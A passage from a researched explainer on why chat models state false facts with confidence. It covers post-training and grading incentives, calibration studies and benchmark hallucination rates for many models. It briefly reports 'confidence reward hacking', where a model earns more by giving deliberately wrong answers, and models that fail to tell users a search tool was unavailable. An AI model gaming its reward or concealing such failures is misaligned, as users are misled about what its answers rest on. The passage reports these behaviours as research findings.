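Missing facts seem to explain few of the errors on the scientist questions described in the previous section. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those cases, it had correctly answered separate questions about both of the facts it needed. Across all models and settings, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors.

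According to Hu and colleagues, frequent associations in the training text can also mislead a model about everyday matters. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 questions of this type, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.8% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

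The singleton rate can't explain these mistakes, since the facts are familiar or given in the question. More reasoning helped some models a lot, cutting Claude's errors on the scientist questions to 6.2%, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly worse.

The evidence for frequency as the cause is indirect, because Hu and colleagues could not examine the models' training data. Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which rules out the simplest version of the idea, that a model just picks the more famous name. Errors were also less common when at least one of the pair was very famous. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 5.1% for those pairs and 10.9% for the rest. The singleton account would predict a difference in this direction, since the training data repeat facts about famous people many times.

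## Why chat models guess with confidence instead of saying they do not know

In the 2022 launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI gave three reasons why plausible but wrong answers were hard to prevent. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning misled the model, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", while the example answers reflected what the human trainer knew.

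All three reasons concern post-training. After pretraining, a model guesses at facts it hasn't learned, but this would do little harm if post-training taught it to say it doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong.

### How imitation can teach guessing

Suppose a trainer writes an example answer to a question asking for the title of a scientist's dissertation, and she looks up the title to do so. If the model learned the title in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it learned. If it didn't, it can't predict the words of the title, but it can still lower its loss by making title-like phrases more probable. After many such examples, the model learns to answer questions about titles with a title. The trainer's answer is true, but for a model that never learned the title, the right example would have been "I don't know".

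Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, puts the argument in a formula:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the answer and h is a fact that the trainer knows and the model doesn't. The formula means that a model imitating the trainer's answers in effect picks a value for h at random, using the probabilities it assigns to each value, and then writes as if that value were known. The answer sounds assured because the trainer had looked the fact up. If the trainer instead knows less than the model, the model learns to hold back answers it could have given.

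### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model many factual questions, using ten prompts and 17 answers per prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and true answers that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts.

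The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them made almost no difference to its accuracy on new questions. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did a lot of harm. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

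When all the fine-tuning examples were unknown facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to other kinds of questions, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. But their main measure is accuracy, which would also fall if fine-tuning damaged the stored facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found such damage. Fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly made it worse at recalling people it had learned about in pretraining, and mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped.

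*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of a learned habit, because it compares three copies of Llama 2 7B that were fine-tuned on the same trivia questions and differed only in the example answers. The first copy was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave wrong answers more often as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the questions that the base model usually got wrong, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity.

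The third copy shows why trainers can't fix the problem just by adding examples of admitting ignorance. The examples have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, which the trainer can't find without testing the model. Some developers now do this. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

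### What caution costs

Gekhman and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model on a set in which half the facts were unknown to it, with the answers to those facts replaced by "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. The version trained with the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions, but right answers also fell, to 36.3%.

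OpenAI described this trade-off in 2022. In the launch post, it also wrote that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly, so some of its abstentions had little to do with what it knew. Two weeks later, OpenAI addressed this problem with an update that made ChatGPT decline fewer questions.

The lack of a source of truth affects the reward model too. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, these models also gave a default rating to answers to unfamiliar questions. If all the unfamiliar examples in their training data were correct answers, they rated unfamiliar answers as correct. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can earn high scores for invented details. In tests on biographies and plot summaries, chatbots wrote more accurate text when trained with reward models that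 avoided overrating unfamiliar answers.

### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows how post-training changed GPT-4's confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI treated the probability the model assigned to each letter from A to D as its confidence in that option. It then sorted these probabilities into bins and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of its options that were correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of options in each bin. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 options and 70 of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 10 percentage points.

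Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities a poorer guide to when it was right. The average gap between its probabilities and its actual accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points in the base model, which is close to perfect, to 7.4. The post-trained model was not worse informed, and it did much better than the base model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Here, "calibration" means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that abstains needs this kind of calibration to tell which answers to withhold. In the previous section's theorem, the word meant a match with the statistics of real text, which a model has to give up to abstain reliably.

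*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers one explanation for the change. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies, but reinforcement learning does not. The paper therefore predicts that both reinforcement learning and writing out a chain of reasoning can break calibration.

Newer open models show the same pattern as GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU.

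| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
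| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, though calibration worsened less for the larger model in each family. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points, about 13 from the training itself and the rest from the chat format, which marks who is speaking. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence. The researchers chose the answers, so this bias doesn't depend on the model having picked the answer itself.

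### Confidence in words

A user normally doesn't see these probabilities and has to judge how reliable an answer is by its wording. A model can give its answer a probability of 40% and still state it without qualification.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023, including GPT-4, worded their answers to 284 MMLU questions. When the prompt didn't mention certainty, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When asked to include one, the models used phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than ones such as "I'm not sure". Answers with a confident phrase were right more often than answers with a hedge (53% against 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

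Zhou and colleagues then showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" just as often. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore seem certain just by leaving out any sign of doubt.

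Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B to rate answers as a percentage, its calibration error was 41 points, compared with 11 points when they read its confidence from the probability of the word "true". But earlier work they cite found that a post-trained model's stated percentages were better calibrated than its internal probabilities. Part of the difference may come from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' method. They asked about all four options, so three of every four answers were wrong, and a model that expresses high confidence in everything does badly on such a test.

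Several findings suggest that human feedback encourages chat models to sound confident. Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfident wording. They also found that the people whose ratings were used for post-training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that two models gave a wide range of confidence scores before they were trained on human preferences and mostly high scores afterward. It also found that reward models tended to prefer confident answers whether or not they were correct.

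*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models learn to assert things by default mainly because raters reward answers that look like knowledge and penalise admissions of doubt. The measurements support the direction of this effect, but they don't show how much of a current model's guessing it explains.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many reasoning models now train with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, so the reward can depend on whether an answer is correct. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", and most benchmarks use the same rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why false statements persist after post-training.

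Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under this rule, it can expect 0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing wins at any probability above zero, even for a birthday picked at random from 365 dates. The result changes if a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − L(1 − p)

With a penalty of 3, the model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Answering is better than abstaining only when p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0, which means that p must be above the threshold

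t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if more than | Expected score when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without penalizing wrong answers by giving partial credit for "I don't know." If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

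Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Rewards in reinforcement learning shape the model more directly. Kang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for abstaining. When that reward was also −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it was 0, they abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

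Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks from four leaderboards to see how common the accuracy rule is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

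Accuracy scores can mislead, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which mostly abstained. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from abstaining.

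### Hidden and stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They also tested a simple way to reduce false statements. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it answers "I don't know". This method is similar to semantic entropy but takes less computation. In each cell of the table, the first number is the model's ordinary average score and the second is its score with this method.

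| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

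Most benchmarks hide the rule and have no penalty. Under those conditions the method lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also prevented many errors, which can be calculated from the difference between the first two columns of scores. GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

When the rule was stated, the method helped every model at every penalty. The result is less striking at a penalty of zero, where the method was different. Abstaining makes no sense when errors aren't penalized, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The comparison shows that a flexible method can do well under every stated rule, but not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

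Stating the rule also led the models to adjust their ordinary answers to the stakes, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

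Researchers have also changed the reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it gets 1 or −1, which averages 0.2. If it states 60%, it gets 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36, and no other number does better. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

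They trained models on questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs of text, and removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
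| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model trained only for right answers had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests, the calibration error fell to 21 points, which is a clear improvement but still large.

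This reward also follows from the grading argument. Because a developer doesn't know how much each user minds an error, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats every threshold t from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages suitably scaled scores over them. The result is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward.

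Other rewards that look similar can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the calibration term is the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stated with 60% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, which is higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and works out conditions that prevent it.

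Good calibration doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods. Damani and colleagues' reward barely penalizes a wild guess if the model states a confidence near zero, so the model has no reason to abstain. Someone still has to set a confidence threshold and withhold the answers below it, which also removes some correct ones. For example, a 75% threshold would remove the answers a perfectly calibrated model gives with 60% confidence, and 60% of those would have been correct.

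Two projects from October 2026 extend these rewards. *CalibraRL* (2026), which is for models that look up documents, adds a reward for declining to answer that depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning.

### Is grading the main cause?

The history of ChatGPT suggests that grading is not the whole explanation. The first version guessed freely, although its reinforcement learning used human rankings rather than right-or-wrong scores. None of the three reasons OpenAI gave in 2022 mentioned benchmarks. Kang and colleagues also produced guessing by training a model only to imitate examples, with no score to maximise. Even if every leaderboard penalised errors, trainers would still write example answers containing facts the model doesn't know, and raters might still prefer the more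 confident of two replies.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists accuracy-based grading as one of several causes, along with post-training, the chat format and models' tendency to agree with users. It treats the lack of measurement as the problem common to all of them, because developers have little reason to preserve calibration if nobody reports it.

Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a useful method look bad. But they didn't train any models, so the experiment can't settle how much grading matters or show that new leaderboards would lead developers to build more careful models. The training experiments are better evidence that incentives affect guessing, but they concern rewards, which a developer can change without waiting for new benchmarks.

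A stated rule also helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that current models often overestimate that chance. In OpenAI's 2025 preprint, an open model gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew.

In ordinary use, few people state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the harm from an error depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the user doesn't explain the stakes, the model has to infer them from the question.

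## How often ChatGPT and similar models state false facts

OpenAI has found false information in about 5% to 17% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5, depending on the test and whether the model could search the web.

### Short answers: right, wrong or not attempted

A short factual question, such as one about a date of birth, has one right answer, so a grader can mark each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. SimpleQA does this with questions that are harder than most of what people ask. The scores in the previous section imply that Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and 30% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Claude gave slightly more wrong answers overall, but on the questions each model didn't get right, Gemini was much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

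| Wrong answers as a share of | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28% | 30% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 28% | 45% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 97% | 48% |

The first row shows the chance that a model answers one of these questions falsely. The second is more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer a model has already given. The third shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining, and Gemini does badly on this measure.

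### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third measure and calls it the hallucination rate. Its test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, defines the rate as

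hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 23 April that GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, more than any other model, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model answered 0.86 × 43% = 37% of all the questions wrongly. The remaining 6% were partly right or unanswered. The test's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, confirms this, because 57 − 37 equals GPT-5.5's published score of 20.

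GPT-5.5 gave about 0.65 false answers for every correct one, a ratio of 37 to 57. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* incorrectly gives the ratio as 1.51, which is 86 divided by 57.

The same arithmetic gives approximate results for two rivals from their published hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model, April 2026 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
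|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave many more wrong answers, because it hardly ever declined to answer. Benchmarks reward this, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Scores on the test have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026 the best score was 33. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. A later Artificial Analysis results page gives Astra net scores of 43 and 44 at two lower settings. If Astra scored about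 the same at its highest setting, it got roughly 19% of all questions wrong there, and Sol got roughly 39% wrong.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the newer results can't be compared directly with the older ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% right and a net score of 67, which means it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at about 57%, because that rate counts only the questions the model didn't get right.

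A low rate can also be misleading. On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. On the old version, the lowest was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it probably got its low rate by declining to answer almost all the other questions.

### Long answers: one claim at a time

A biography can contain both true and false statements, so graders split it into claims and check each one. Suppose a chatbot writes that the computer scientist Waxwing "was born in Leeds in 1951 and took his doctorate at Edinburgh with a dissertation on sparse graphs". This sentence contains four claims, about his birthplace, birth year, university and dissertation topic. If only the topic is wrong, the error rate for the sentence is 25%.

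If the rest of the biography makes eight more claims, all true, then one claim in 12 is false, a rate of 8%. If the chatbot adds 12 safe statements, such as that Waxwing published research and taught students, the rate falls to 4%, although the reader still gets the same false topic. Measuring the share of answers that contain at least one error avoids this problem, because padding doesn't remove the error. But a biography with one mistake then counts the same as one with ten, and short answers tend to score better.

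OpenAI reports both measures, along with the number of correct claims per answer, so that a model can't look better just by writing less. In August 2025 it compared four models on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
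|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, quick answers | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

If the 6.8 correct claims in a typical GPT-4o answer are 87.1% of its claims, the answer makes about 7.8 claims, and about one is false. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about one false claim in every three answers. Only 4.8% of its answers contained a major false claim, so many of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

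OpenAI used an AI model with web access to grade the answers, according to Aigazine, a news site about AI. The method depends on this checker, which can miss an error or use false information from a website. Someone also has to decide which errors are "major".

### OpenAI's own figures from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI has changed its tests so often that its figures don't form one continuous series. In its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests with deliberately difficult questions. It did not use the same tests for later models.

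Newer models don't always hallucinate less. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. Candid.Technology noted that this was twice the rate of o1, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right and more wrong ones, but that it needed to do more research to explain the result.

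GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI describes its quick version as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning version as the successor to o3. In the table above, the share of answers with a major false claim is 44% lower for the quick version than for GPT-4o, and 78% lower for the reasoning version than for o3.

OpenAI published new figures when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The first column below comes from Mashable's report on them, as quoted in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025). The other two columns come from Aigazine and appear to be the results with browsing on.

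| Reasoning model | Answers with errors, no browsing | Answers with a major error, browsing | False claims, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 appears in both tables. Between August and December, its rate of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model is unlikely to have moved the two measures in opposite directions, so the difference probably comes mostly from the test. Comparing GPT-4o's 12.9% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement.

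OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. The gains were largest when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations that had already produced errors.

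OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. These scores probably don't measure factual errors in general, because the post lists the benchmark with alignment tests. The post also says that Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misdescribe its own abilities, which is close to the ratio of the two scores.

Archived copies of the page show that OpenAI also changed the numbers to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publishing them, then restored the originals (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", including how many items it contains.

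### Answers to everyday questions

Independent tests with ordinary questions avoid some of these problems. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report of a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The audit covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

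The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Their errors were often statements that were true of another time or place. Some gave an old figure or policy as the current one, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which a single marker asking each question once could easily have missed.

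Full Fact got worse results in an earlier trial using false claims that were circulating online. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

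The companies disputed how well the trial represented their products. Full Fact had used the interfaces for software developers, which OpenAI said differ from the ChatGPT that consumers use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that when it repeated the test on its website, the answers consistently debunked the same claims. These are reasonable objections to applying the results to the current apps, but a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so instead of calling it genuine.

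Other studies have used more questions. The Open Data Institute generated more than 22,000 questions about British public services, such as how to apply for a benefit, and compared the models' answers with the government's website. The models gave many correct answers but were less reliable on specialised questions and rarely admitted that they didn't know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also found that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure includes answers with no false statements.

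BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit of answers to health questions. Half of the answers were rated "problematic", a broader category than "false", so the share of false answers may be lower.

### What web search changes

A model with search can put a relevant page in its context and copy the fact from there, so it depends less on what it learned in training. If Aigazine's figures are the ones with browsing on, search cut the share of answers with errors from 16.8% to 7.3% for GPT-5 and from 10.9% to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

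Full Fact's trial shows that a model's accuracy depends heavily on what a search can find. Full Fact's reporters asked the same questions again after publishing their fact checks. All the models that had got the Ryanair picture wrong then gave the right answer, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they debunked other claims. Before publication, a search for the same claims would mostly have found the posts spreading them.

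Chatbots can state false facts even when an accurate source is available. After Full Fact published its check on an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, two Gemini models still said the picture was real. Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check on that claim appeared, Grok dropped it but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

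The model may also base its answer on an unreliable page. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An answer with links can be as false as one without them, even though it looks better supported.

A study led by Matthew DeVerna also found that models did poorly at fact-checking claims. It measured their accuracy with macro F1, a score that gives each possible verdict equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect results. Without search, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that they still did poorly with reasoning and web search, but much better when the researchers supplied carefully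 chosen evidence. This suggests that finding the right source was a large part of the difficulty.

Web search may have made chatbots repeat more false news claims for a time. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, asks leading chatbots about such claims and counts how often they repeat them. The average rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over that year, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes. Because both changes happened together, the audit can't show how much of the rise came from search.

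The rate was still more than 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit covered only ten claims, so a few difficult ones could shift the average. Later that year, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

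When the search tool fails, the model should tell the user that it couldn't look anything up. OpenAI tests this by giving models a task that needs search while the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without a warning, a user may assume that the answer is based on a current source when it comes entirely from training.

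### Which questions still go wrong

Models seldom get widely repeated facts wrong but are much less reliable on obscure ones, for reasons given in the section on pretraining. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, describes a test of this that uses facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate in Anthropic's comparison but still answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly. The same model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA.

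Exact dates are difficult for these models because an answer that is close is still wrong. In Full Fact's trial, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a London march in September 2025 for one of a May 2026 march by the same movement.

A citation requires several exact details, and one mistake makes it wrong. Search helps a lot because the model can copy the details from the publisher's page, but a real reference may still not support the sentence it follows.

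Even a model with search can make mistakes about recent events, because reliable reports may not exist yet. Mistakes about recently changed rules are harder to notice. For example, someone who asks about a benefit may get an answer that was correct last year, with a link to an official page that is also out of date.

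## Why a model builds on an error it can recognise

A chatbot that answers a question wrongly will usually go on to explain its answer. Some of the false statements in the explanation are there only because they fit the wrong answer. The same model may reject them if asked about them in a new conversation.

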